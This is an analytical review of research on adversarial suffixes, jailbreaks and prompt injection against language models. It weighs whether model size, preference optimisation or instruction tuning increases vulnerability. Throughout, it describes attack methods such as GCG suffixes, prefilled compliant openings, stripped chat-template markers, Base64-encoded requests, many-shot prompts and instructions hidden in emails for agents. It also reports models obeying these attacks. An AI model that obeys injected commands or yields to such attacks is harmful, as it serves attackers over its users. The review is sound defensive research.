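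These averages are misleading, because a source on which an attack rarely works can produce an enormous ratio. DrAttack succeeded on only 2.5% of requests against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If its prompts then succeeded 20% of the time elsewhere, the ratio for that source would be 8, enough to pull the average for all four sources above 2 even if the other three ratios were 0.4. Dividing the average success rate on the targets by the average on the four sources avoids this problem:

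| Attack | Average on sources (%) | Average on targets (%) | Published average ratio | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | 74.3 | 43.4 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| PAIR | 39.0 | 28.4 | 1.34 | 0.73 |
| Flip | 43.9 | 22.9 | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| DrAttack | 26.1 | 11.4 | 2.62 | 0.44 |

By this calculation, all four attacks were less effective in transfer. Prompts from a well-defended source may still work better on weaker targets, and if they do, we would expect high ratios like those published. But the weakly aligned model would then be the more exposed one, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues suggest. The paper averages its transfer results over the three targets, so the targets can't be compared by size.

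Suffixes tuned on small models can work on far more capable ones. *SALSA* reports that suffixes learned from attacks on models with 1.5B to 8B parameters succeeded on 99% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 45% against the newer GPT-4o. A request counted as a success if any of several suffixes worked. OpenAI has not published the size of either model.

### Do these mechanisms make larger or more obedient models easier to attack?

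Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in chat models of up to 72B parameters, including several sizes of the same families. But the studies above that measured what suffixes do inside a model stopped at 13B and did not compare sizes within a family, so any prediction about how size affects exposure to suffixes is an inference. The refusal direction gives some reason to expect stronger safety training to reduce exposure. In three of Ball and colleagues' four models, suffixes transferred less often to requests that pointed further along the refusal direction. If safety training moves harmful requests further along it, suffixes should transfer less often. However, this relationship was measured between requests on the same model, and it may not hold between models with different amounts of safety training.

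Researchers could test the size claim more directly by running the M-Spoiler suffixes through Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B and measuring how far each suffix moves the activations. They would need a direction for the verdict "harmful" instead of the one for refusal, and could find it with Yamamura and Ganguli's method for grades. If the suffixes moved the 70B model's activations no further than the 7B model's, the rise in success with partner size would probably have another cause.

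The evidence on instruction following is more mixed. Further training on harmless instructions can weaken refusals. *Unleashing the Unseen* reports fine-tuning Llama 2 7B in separate runs on 1,000 harmless examples each. The model had answered none of the harmful requests before, but it answered 20.2% after training on ordinary examples and 80.4% after training on examples whose answers were all numbered points. But this test used no suffixes, and the large difference between the two datasets suggests that the kind of training matters more than the amount.

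The grading study has the best evidence that a suffix can work by passing for an instruction. All three of its best suffixes contained the word "user" near the start, and removing it greatly reduced their effect on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Many chat templates use this word to mark the beginning of the user's message. Yamamura and Ganguli suspect that it leads the grader to treat the rest of the suffix as the user's opinion and grade in line with it. The suffixes lowered grades when the researchers replaced the words of praise with their opposites, which supports this explanation.

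To find the source of the weakness, the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B twice on the same roughly two million conversations. The only difference was that the second template used a new special marker in place of the word "user". The suffixes raised grades much less on the second model. Since both models had the same amount of instruction training, the weakness seems to come from how a model recognises who is speaking, not from how strongly it follows instructions. However, the researchers tested only suffixes tuned on the original Llama, and a new search on the modified model might find a different weakness.

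## Two kinds of alignment training compared

Liu and colleagues also suggest that stronger alignment makes models more exposed to suffixes. In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy compared models given safety training through preference optimisation with models that were only fine-tuned to imitate example responses. Suffixes worked more often on the fine-tuned models, including some that refused nearly every plain harmful request. If preference optimisation counts as the stronger form of alignment, this result is the opposite of what Liu and colleagues suggest.

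### Thirteen open models

The models have between 2B and 13B parameters. For each one except MPT 7B Chat, the team used GCG to tune three 20-token suffixes, spending up to 24 hours on each. Each suffix had to work on 25 varied AdvBench requests at once. The team classified the answers with Llama Guard, a model trained to detect harmful content, which agreed fairly well with human labels (0.72, where 1 is perfect).

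Meade and colleagues report how much a suffix raises the attack success rate above the model's rate without one, counting any fall as zero. These are the results for suffixes tuned on the model itself:

| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers without a suffix (%) | Rise with a suffix (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Preference optimisation | 8 | 50.7 |
| Gemma 7B | Preference optimisation | 0 | 44.0 |
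| Llama 2 7B Chat | Preference optimisation | 0 | 29.3 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Preference optimisation | 0 | 4.0 |
| Starling 7B alpha | Preference optimisation | 0 | 40.0 |
| Starling 7B beta | Preference optimisation | 0 | 32.0 |
| Guanaco 7B | Fine-tuning only | 16 | 54.7 |
| Guanaco 13B | Fine-tuning only | 8 | 60.0 |
| Koala 7B | Fine-tuning only | 32 | 40.0 |
| OpenChat 3.5 7B | Fine-tuning only | 0 | 53.3 |
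| Vicuna 7B | Fine-tuning only | 8 | 65.3 |
| Vicuna 13B | Fine-tuning only | 0 | 41.3 |

The average rise is 33 points for the preference-optimised models and 52 for the fine-tuned ones. But the groups overlap, since Gemma 2B's rise is larger than Koala's or Vicuna 13B's. Only Llama 2 13B Chat fits the description in the paper's abstract of preference-optimised models as "extremely hard to jailbreak" even when attacked directly.

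In three of the four families with two sizes, the suffixes also had less effect on the larger model. This is weak evidence against the claim that larger models are more exposed, because every search was limited to 24 hours and completes fewer steps in that time on a larger model.

The difference between the groups was clearer when the team transferred suffixes from one model to another. Suffixes tuned on Vicuna, or on Vicuna and Guanaco together, had almost no effect on the six preference-optimised models. Transfer to the fine-tuned models was inconsistent, but some were easy to attack. Suffixes tuned on other models raised Koala's rate by up to 39 points.

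### How robust is the robust group?

Llama 2 13B Chat's low score is partly due to GCG usually failing to find effective suffixes, even though they exist. Two of the three suffixes tuned on this model alone produced no harmful answers. Of three more tuned on the 7B and 13B models together, two also produced none, but the third worked on 9 of the 25 requests with the 13B model and 14 with the 7B model.

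The result for Llama 2 7B Chat also depends on the test. Meade and colleagues repeated part of the original GCG experiment with randomly chosen AdvBench requests, and judged success by checking the responses for refusal phrases. The average success rate was 50%, and the best of three suffixes reached 84.6%. Later attacks have improved on GCG. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* reports a search that did better than GCG on the same model and took about 2.5 minutes instead of 81.

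The preference-optimised models are therefore harder to attack than the fine-tuned ones, but not immune. Preference optimisation may not be the reason. The models come from different developers and were trained on different data, and several of the preference-optimised ones also went through extensive human red-teaming. Their system messages (standing instructions placed before the user's request) differed too. Llama 2 and Starling received an instruction to avoid harmful content, while Vicuna and Guanaco received only a description of a helpful and polite assistant. The system messages can't explain the whole gap, because Gemma had none and OpenChat had the same one as Llama 2.

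### Models that refuse but give way to suffixes

Some of these differences disappear in a second experiment, in which the researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B in several ways. They trained one model on Llama 2 7B Chat's answers, another on general instructions with 2,000 safety examples mixed in, and a third on synthetic answers based on a short list of written guidelines. All three used Llama 2 Chat's system message.

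On plain requests from five test sets, these models gave harmful answers 0.2%, 2.1% and 4.8% of the time on average, close to Llama 2 7B Chat's 0%. After 100 steps of GCG, the attack success rate had risen by at least 40 percentage points on each of them but did not rise on Llama 2 7B Chat. The model trained on Llama 2 Chat's answers had learned to refuse plain requests as Llama 2 Chat does, but it had not gained the same resistance to suffixes.

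Suffixes tuned on the fine-tuned models using 25 requests also worked on other kinds of request, including hate speech and fraud. More fine-tuning may not fix this. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) found that spending more compute on fine-tuning did not improve the trade-off between safety and unnecessary refusals, although that result does not concern suffixes.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, so a model can pass ordinary tests by learning to open with a refusal and still be exposed to attack. Llama 2 7B Chat began its answers to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending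 on the phrase, when the researchers started its answers with a stock refusal.

When the researchers supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models' rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50%. Ordinary tests miss this weakness because, without an attack, the model nearly always starts with a refusal. GCG exploits it by searching for a suffix that makes a compliant opening likely.

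Qi and colleagues think nothing in standard training pushes alignment past the first few words of an answer. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse to continue. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers. Once nearly all of them start with a refusal, what it would write after a harmful opening hardly affects its score.

Shallow safety training can explain why suffixes work at all, but not why they work better on fine-tuned models, since the evidence for it comes from Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B, which are both in the preference-optimised group. Perhaps preference optimisation makes the opening refusal harder to override because it penalises compliant answers as well as rewarding refusals, whereas fine-tuning only teaches the model to imitate refusals. Neither study tests this.

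### The same starting model, trained two ways

A fair comparison of training methods starts from the same model and uses the same data. Meade and colleagues did this with a 1.3B model and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. They fine-tuned one copy of the model and trained another with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The DPO copy gave harmful answers to 2.8% of plain requests on average, compared with 8.3% for the fine-tuned copy. However, GCG attacks succeeded just as quickly and about as often against the DPO copy as against the fine-tuned one.

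This is the study's best-controlled comparison, and it shows no benefit from preference optimisation against suffixes. The team suggests that the model may have been too small, or the data insufficient, for the training to work. The data may also have taught little about safety. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that 87.2% of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF's single-turn conversations were safe. Annotators had often rejected them for being less helpful, so a model trained on these pairs learns a mixture of helpfulness and safety.

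Starling alpha is OpenChat with further reinforcement learning, so the two models make another useful pair. Suffixes tuned on each model raised the attack success rate on that model by 53.3 points for OpenChat and 40.0 for Starling alpha. With 75 trials per model, chance could explain this difference, and HarmBench found almost no difference between the two. Suffixes tuned on OpenChat also raised the rate on Starling alpha by 54.7 points, about as much as on OpenChat. The extra training evidently did little to block suffixes that worked on the earlier model.

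Both pairs suggest that the label "preference-optimised" is a poor predictor of resistance to suffixes. The scale of Meta's safety work on Llama 2 may matter more than the training method the model shares with Starling.

### More effective safety training on one model

Kumar and colleagues varied the quality of safety training while keeping the model and data fixed. They started from versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B with the built-in safety training removed. They then filtered two public datasets so that every pair had a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one, and trained the models with direct preference optimisation, which minimises

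$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen reference copy, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training discourages the model from departing from that copy. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the unsafe answer to the safe one, compared with the reference.

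The staged version presents the easiest pairs first, those where the model's own answer is already closer to the safe one. It also divides the data into three parts and replaces the reference model with the newly trained model after each part, so the model has to widen the gap between safe and unsafe answers again at every stage.

The researchers tuned GCG suffixes on a version of the model that still had its built-in safety training, then transferred them. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on plain AdvBench requests and under GCG:

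| Safety training | Llama 3, plain | Llama 3, GCG | Qwen3, plain | Qwen3, GCG | Yi 1.5, plain | Yi 1.5, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8 | 67.6 | 94.4 | 68.8 | 73.1 | 67.1 |
| Standard | 15.6 | 23.6 | 45.9 | 31.6 | 2.1 | 16.4 |
| Staged | 7.8 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 13.4 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

GCG succeeded less often on all three models when safety training was more effective. The average success rate across five attacks, including one that tunes a suffix on the target model, also fell from 37.4% with standard training to 20.9% with staged training.

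Much of this improvement comes from ordinary refusal, though. Without safety training, the models complied with most plain requests, so a suffix was mostly unnecessary. With standard training, the rate under GCG was 8 percentage points above the rate for plain requests on Llama 3 and 14 points above it on Yi, but 14 points below it on Qwen3. With staged training, the suffix added between 2 and 4 points on every model. These differences are approximate because the two tests may not have used the same requests. Alignment does therefore create exposure to suffixes in one trivial sense, since a suffix can only overcome refusal in a model that would otherwise refuse.

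Staged training also had a stronger effect later in unsafe answers. Between token positions 20 and 100, standard training lowered the log probability of each token by an average of 3.3, and staged training by 9.0. Standard training therefore made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and staged training about 8,000 times. Attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer also worked less often after staged training. On Qwen3, their success rate was 60.0% with standard training and 23.5% with staged training.

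This fits the argument for deeper training, but the staged models also learned to refuse more reliably from the start, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Qi and colleagues targeted depth more directly and found that training a model on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals often made it more robust to common attacks. Such training may be able to build on what models already represent. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), internal signs that an answer is harmful get stronger as the answer continues, although they show up clearly only at the special tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn.

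Kumar and colleagues gave Yi four passes over the data per stage of preference training instead of five, because the fifth slightly worsened its answers. They attribute this to over-optimisation, but don't report whether the fifth pass also made the model easier to attack.

Safety gained through preference optimisation can also be fragile. In *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), two attacks that use written prompts rather than suffixes succeeded least often after direct preference optimisation. Further training on harmless examples then raised the attacks' success rates by 27 points on average, the largest increase for any method compared, though the rates were still the lowest.

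### Size and safety training together

Kumar and colleagues also ran a small experiment that can test the combined reading of the claim, in which size and alignment increase exposure only together. They applied both standard and staged training to Qwen3 models with 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters.

Larger models were less safe with standard training, but with staged training the average attack success rate stayed between 8% and 12% at every size. The rate with standard training was about 5 points higher at 1.7B and 26 to 27 points higher at the two larger sizes, which implies roughly 13–17% for the smallest model and 34–39% for the other two.

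So exposure increased with size only under the weaker form of safety training, whereas the claim is that larger models with stronger alignment are more exposed. But the attack results are averages that include attacks without suffixes, and the researchers trained each model only once. Results can vary a lot between runs. In the main experiment, the harmful response rate of Qwen3 8B with standard training on plain AdvBench requests had a standard deviation of 10 points across three runs.

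The rise with size may also come from the training method. To save compute, the researchers left each model's original parameters fixed and trained small added components, which make up a smaller share of a larger model. The same training may therefore have affected the 8B model less than the 1.7B one.

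## Does following instructions better make a model easier to mislead?

In most of the comparisons so far, more safety training has not made models more exposed to suffixes. Liu and colleagues, however, blame a different part of alignment training, "over-optimization toward instruction-following behavior". They don't describe the mechanism, but the likely one is that annotators prefer answers that do what the prompt asks, so training rewards compliance and the model learns to treat more of its prompt as instructions, whoever wrote them. An attacker's string would then influence the answer more than it would in a less compliant model.

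Training does reward compliance, but it doesn't follow that better instruction following makes a model easier to mislead. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an email and tells the model to ignore any requests inside it, and the email asks for a poem. A model that writes the poem has disobeyed the user, so better instruction following should make this mistake rarer. Training for compliance would make models easier to mislead only if it made them less selective about whose instructions they follow, which isn't the same as making them better at following instructions.

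The third step is hard to test with existing evidence, most of which concerns prompt injection. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material that a model processes, such as an email or a web page. The instructions are usually in plain language, whereas most GCG suffixes are gibberish. The M-Spoiler experiment is also hard to interpret, because the partner models may have conformed to Qwen2's opinion without obeying the suffix.

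### Over-optimisation in the technical sense

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the range in which raising the score on an imperfect measure strictly lowers the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgments are expensive, they used a 6B reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3M to 3B parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the 6B one.

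They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance $d$ from the starting model. This is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved. With reinforcement learning, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its training data. The score rises at first, peaks, and then falls. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The score is back at its starting level at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far from the start. Meanwhile, the small reward model's score keeps rising.

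Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Similarly, a reward model that had only seen prompts in which every instruction came from the user might also reward obedience to an attacker. That would be over-optimisation in the technical sense if the reward kept rising while the language model became worse at doing what its users wanted.

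The M-Spoiler study measured neither reward scores nor instruction following, so we cannot tell whether any of its models had passed the peak. Liu and colleagues appear to use "over-optimization" loosely, to mean too much training of one kind.

The technical research also doesn't suggest that larger models are more prone to over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues optimised a 1.2B and a 6B model against the same reward model, and used a larger reward model to provide the true score. The true score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model for both. The gap between the two reward models' scores, which indicates how far training had exploited the smaller reward model's flaws, was also nearly the same. They tried only two sizes, so they could have missed a trend. Larger reward models and more comparison data did reduce over-optimisation, and developers of large chat models can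 usually afford both.

More training doesn't have to lead past the peak, either. Developers can collect new comparisons as the model changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues worked out what this would do under simplifying assumptions. With $k$ equal rounds, the true score becomes

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

which moves the peak $k$ times further out.

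Direct preference optimisation and related methods can over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fitted their results when GPT-4's preferences were used as a proxy for true quality. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. If over-optimisation did make models easier to mislead, this result would give more reason to worry about small models than large ones.

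### Helpfulness against safety

An earlier paper, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), also linked jailbreaks to instruction following. It proposed that safety training fails in two ways. One is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two goals conflict with the third. The other is mismatched generalisation, which occurs when a model can understand a request that its safety training doesn't cover.

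To test the first idea, Wei and colleagues gave 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, along with an instruction to begin its answer agreeably. It answered seven of them (22%), compared with two (6%) when the instruction specified a neutral greeting instead. With a set of rules against typical refusal wording, it answered eight (25%), and with the rules reversed it answered none. These counts are small, but the differences suggest that the content of the instructions mattered, not just the presence of extra text.

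Instruction following explains only part of this effect. It leads the model to produce the agreeable opening, and then the tendency to continue text plausibly, learned in pretraining, makes a sudden refusal unlikely. GCG searches directly for a string that makes such an opening probable, so a suffix could exploit that tendency without the model treating the suffix as an instruction.

Mismatched generalisation gives a clearer reason why size would matter. When Wei and colleagues wrote requests in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, GPT-4 answered 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they describe as smaller, answered 3%, and 91% of its responses were unclear, apparently because it couldn't read Base64. The more capable model was more exposed because it understood more than its safety training covered. Wei and colleagues conclude that making models larger won't solve the problem and may make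 it worse.

Other attacks in the same study showed the opposite pattern, working less often on GPT-4. A hostile system message worked on 88% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 53% with GPT-4. The most effective role-play prompt worked on 97% and 75%, respectively. The more capable model was therefore more vulnerable to some attacks and less vulnerable to others. If the tester could choose the best attack for each request, both models failed on every request.

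A gibberish suffix only partly fits the idea of mismatched generalisation. Safety training probably includes few such strings, but a suffix doesn't contain an encoded request that only a more capable model could read. So the reason GPT-4 did worse on Base64 doesn't obviously apply to suffixes.

Both ideas are still hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could confirm their account only indirectly because they had no access to the training of the commercial models they tested. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the reasons for these failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that models can resist individually, on the theory that safety training does not cover the combination.

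### Learning from the prompt

The weakness may come from something more basic than instruction following. Millière (2023) argues in *The Alignment Problem in Context* that models are both useful and vulnerable because they can learn a task from the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. For example, a model given a few English sentences with French translations can translate a new sentence without any change to its parameters.

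Research on small, simplified models suggests that in-context learning may work like a temporary form of training. The model picks out examples from the prompt and adjusts its internal calculations to fit them. Millière reasons that if large models do the same, a prompt could temporarily undo safety training, much as further training can undo it permanently. He cites a study in which fine-tuning on just 100 harmful questions and answers made a model break its safety rules in over 99% of later tests. Longer prompts make the problem worse because they can hold more examples.

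Many-shot jailbreaking, which Anthropic researchers described in 2024, exploits a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. The attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a real harmful question. Larger models tended to be more vulnerable, plausibly because they learned faster from the examples.

But this supports the claim about size, not the explanation based on instruction following, because models acquire in-context learning during pretraining, before anyone trains them to be assistants. Millière also notes that an attacker needs a longer prompt to undermine a model that starts out better aligned, which is the opposite of what the claim about alignment predicts.

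A suffix of 20 tokens has almost no room for examples, so it would have to work differently. Millière hypothesises that a short prompt can trigger a pattern of behaviour the model learned in pretraining, such as a character's way of speaking. His examples are readable role-play prompts. A gibberish suffix might act as a trigger too, but he gives no reason to think that training a model to follow instructions would make this more likely.

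### Does skill at following instructions predict vulnerability?

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, compared models' resistance to injected instructions with their scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of how well models follow users' instructions. Each model had to answer a question from a passage of text that also contained a second question, placed there by the researchers. The system message told the model to ignore any instructions in the passage. They used 1,000 questions from each of four datasets and measured the share of its accuracy that a model lost:

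$$\text{performance drop} = \frac{\text{accuracy without injection} - \text{accuracy with injection}}{\text{accuracy without injection}}$$

They also measured how often the model answered the injected question instead of the user's. Their findings for the eight models were roughly as follows:

| Model | AlpacaEval score (%) | Resistance to injected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.66 | Low |
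| Claude 2 | 91.36 | High |
| Zephyr 7B | 90.60 | Lowest |
| Vicuna 33B | 88.99 | High |
| Vicuna 13B | 82.11 | Intermediate |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 81.09 | Intermediate |
| Alpaca 7B | 26.46 | Low |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | not listed | High |

Models' skill at following instructions poorly predicted their resistance to attacks. Claude 2 was among the most resistant models and Zephyr 7B was the least resistant, although their AlpacaEval scores were almost the same. Alpaca 7B followed instructions badly but still had low resistance. Size was not a reliable predictor either. The larger Vicuna model was more resistant than the smaller one, but Llama 2 70B was less resistant than Llama 2 13B in some tests.

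Li and colleagues nevertheless suggest that some models are "overly instruction-tuned" and respond to any instruction in the prompt, which closely resembles the explanation offered for M-Spoiler. As evidence, they report that weaker models mostly acted on whatever came last. Injected questions worked best at the end of the passage, and putting the user's question last usually helped. But these models may favor recent text whatever its content. The experiment compared finished models from different developers and didn't vary the amount of instruction training, so it can't show that too much instruction training was the cause.

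In a follow-up test, the researchers added a phrase telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions. The three most resistant models lost much more accuracy, while the three least resistant ones barely changed. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that models with a better grasp of the prompt can be easier to compromise with the right phrase. But the least resistant models were already answering many of the injected questions, so the extra phrase may simply have had less room to make them worse.

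In *DecodingTrust* (2023), Wang, Chen and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. They found that GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy on standard tests, but that it produced more toxic text when a system message told it to and agreed with stereotypes more often under hostile instructions. They suggest that this is "potentially" because GPT-4 follows misleading instructions more precisely, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

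These results are hard to reconcile with *Jailbroken*, where a hostile system message worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4. The two studies used different prompts and measured different things, so they could both be right. Even with readable instructions, then, which model is easier to mislead depends on the test. When Wang and colleagues used misleading changes to a text's wording instead of commands, GPT-4 was more resistant than GPT-3.5 on a standard benchmark. If responses to such changes predict responses to suffixes better than responses to openly hostile instructions do, this result counts against the claim.

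### When more capable models do worse

A public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse produced more direct evidence. In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues describe a winning entry that tests prompt injection. The model is instructed to repeat or capitalise sentences and not to obey any commands in them. The last sentence contains a command, and the correct response is to repeat or capitalise it like the others.

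The smallest models couldn't do the copying task. Models trained with about $10^{21}$ operations could, but beyond that point every series did worse as training compute increased. At large scale, the worst results came from two series trained to be assistants, GPT-3 FeedME and Anthropic's models trained on human feedback. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that these models had become better at following instructions, including the injected one.

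This experiment fits the explanation better than any other on prompt injection. The mechanism is plausible, the trend appears in several series, and training to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. But the experiment measures the loss on the correct output, not the share of attacks that succeed. If the probability of the correct word falls from 10% to 1%, the loss doubles from 2.3 to 4.6, though the model would probably have given the wrong word in both cases. The result could therefore partly reflect larger models' greater confidence in a mistake that smaller models also make. The contest also didn't lay out its prompts as a dialogue, the format the Anthropic models usually received, which may have affected their scores.

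Another task from the contest shows that instruction training can also make a model worse at obeying the user. Models had to repeat sentences exactly, including any mistakes. Larger models corrected the mistakes more often, and this tendency was stronger in the same two series.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on this contest's eleven tasks. On six of them, performance that had declined as models grew recovered at the largest sizes. When the prompt included one worked example, performance became flat or recovered on every task where it had declined. The prompt-injection results from 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to much larger models.

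Agents are a more realistic test because they use tools such as email and banking software, so an injected command can cause real harm. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 629 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. In each case, a message hidden in the data told the agent to do the attacker's task first. More capable agents tended to be easier to attack.

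As Debenedetti and colleagues point out, this may be because weak agents fail at the attacker's task even when they try to do it. The success rate is a product of two probabilities:

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{tries the attacker's task}) \times P(\text{completes it} \mid \text{tries})$$

Suppose a weak agent tries 40% of the injected tasks and completes half of those, while a strong agent tries only 25% but completes 90% of them. The strong agent has the higher attack success rate, 22.5% against 20%, although it obeys the attacker less often. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a check in which the agent receives the attacker's task as an ordinary user request. Comparing the agent's results on the injected and ordinary versions shows how many attacks failed because the agent lacked the ability to complete the task.

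In the 2024 study, attacks on agents rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing someone an authentication code. Against the best-performing agents, attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases overall. A separate detector reduced the success rate to 8% without changing how well the agent followed instructions.

### Refusals that depend on the chat format

Instruction training can create a weakness without making a model too obedient. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ChatBug*, argue that the chat template is itself a vulnerability, because models learn to expect its markers and users don't have to include them. They tested two ways of breaking it on AdvBench requests. One removes the markers, and the other adds the first words of a compliant answer in the space reserved for the model's reply. A trained classifier found the following percentages of harmful answers:

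| Model | Plain request | Markers removed | Reply begun with one fixed phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 3.7 | 40.4 | 89.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9 | 55.6 | 83.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.0 | 12.7 | 36.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.0 | 50.0 | 84.2 |

Breaking the template also made GCG more effective. On Llama 2, GCG succeeded 32.9% of the time on its own, 51.2% with the markers removed, and 68.3% with the reply already begun.

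Removing a marker doesn't give the model a new instruction, so excessive compliance probably doesn't explain these results. A better explanation is that models learn to refuse mainly when a prompt looks like the conversations in their training. Without the usual format, they may continue the text, as a base model would. In the study of essay graders, suffixes exploited a similar weakness by including a word that usually marks the start of the user's message.

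Llama 3 was much more vulnerable than Llama 2 here, although both refused every plain request, according to the classifier. The M-Spoiler experiment found a similar gap between the two generations. Both gaps could arise partly because the models' refusals depend to different degrees on how an answer opens, even if the models follow instructions equally well. But in M-Spoiler the models judged requests instead of answering them, so the two gaps may have separate causes.

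### Can training make models less exposed?

If useful models were vulnerable simply because they follow instructions, training against attacks should make them less useful. Jiang and colleagues tested this on Vicuna by training it on examples of their own attacks. They measured its usefulness with MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following scored out of 10:

| Version of Vicuna | Success rate of the best of four template attacks (%) | MT-Bench score |
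|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 6.28 |
| 5 passes over the training data | 33.3 | 6.15 |
| 20 passes over the training data | 6.4 | 6.02 |

Jiang and colleagues consider the loss of 0.26 points significant, since it took Vicuna from about the level of Llama 2 70B Chat to below that of Llama 2 7B Chat. The loss is still small compared with the drop in the attacks' success rate. But the evaluation used the same kinds of attack as the training, so other attacks might still work.

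The result doesn't show that the model became safer because it followed instructions less well. Two other defences lowered the MT-Bench score to 6.07 and 5.93, but the best attack still succeeded 86.2% and 90.0% of the time. A model can therefore become less useful and remain almost as exposed as before.

Another approach is to teach models whose instructions to follow. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank anything in a web page or a tool's output. They reported that this training made GPT-3.5 more resistant to attacks, even types it hadn't seen, with little loss of general ability. Debenedetti and colleagues list training models to separate instructions from data among the defences available in 2024, but considered none of them foolproof.

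These experiments don't establish whether newer models are more exposed in general. Llama 3 did worse than Llama 2 when Jiang and colleagues broke the chat template, while GPT-4 did better or worse than GPT-3.5 depending on the attack. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since changed their models and defences. A fair comparison with the models of late 2026 would have to adapt the attacks to each model and separately count those blocked by a classifier or other safeguard outside the model.

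### From readable instructions to unreadable suffixes

The evidence from prompt injection supports a narrow version of the explanation. Some models trained to follow instructions act on commands they should ignore, and in one test more training compute made this worse. Extending this to adversarial suffixes requires assuming that a gibberish string works like a command. The attention measurements described earlier give some reason to doubt this, because GCG suffixes dominated the model's processing far more than plain commands did. But some suffixes contain meaningful words, so the answer may vary by suffix.

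A controlled experiment could settle the question. Researchers would train several copies of one base model on different amounts of instruction data, keeping the safety data the same. They would measure how well each copy follows its user and how often it obeys injected commands. Then they would tune GCG suffixes on each copy with equal effort and count only the successes that the suffix added. They would also test random strings of the same length to measure how much of the effect came from the extra text alone. They would repeat the experiment with 7B and 70B base models from the same family to test whether size matters.

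If the explanation is right, copies of a model with more instruction training should be easier to mislead with both suffixes and readable commands. If only the readable commands become more effective, the evidence from prompt injection doesn't apply to suffixes. If over-optimisation is involved, extra training beyond some point should also make a copy worse at following its user while its reward score continues to rise.

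A second test would be to train some copies to rank instructions by source. If this protected them from readable commands but not from suffixes, the two attacks would probably work through different mechanisms. If it protected them from both, suffixes might depend on the model mistaking them for instructions. But the training could also have improved refusal in general, so the researchers would have to test the copies on plain harmful requests too.

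The experiment would need many more requests than the 48 in the M-Spoiler comparison. A standard test needs about 385 independent requests per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 50%. The researchers would also have to repeat the training with different random seeds, since chance differences in training can affect robustness as much as a large change in model size.

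## The argument that better alignment makes misalignment easier

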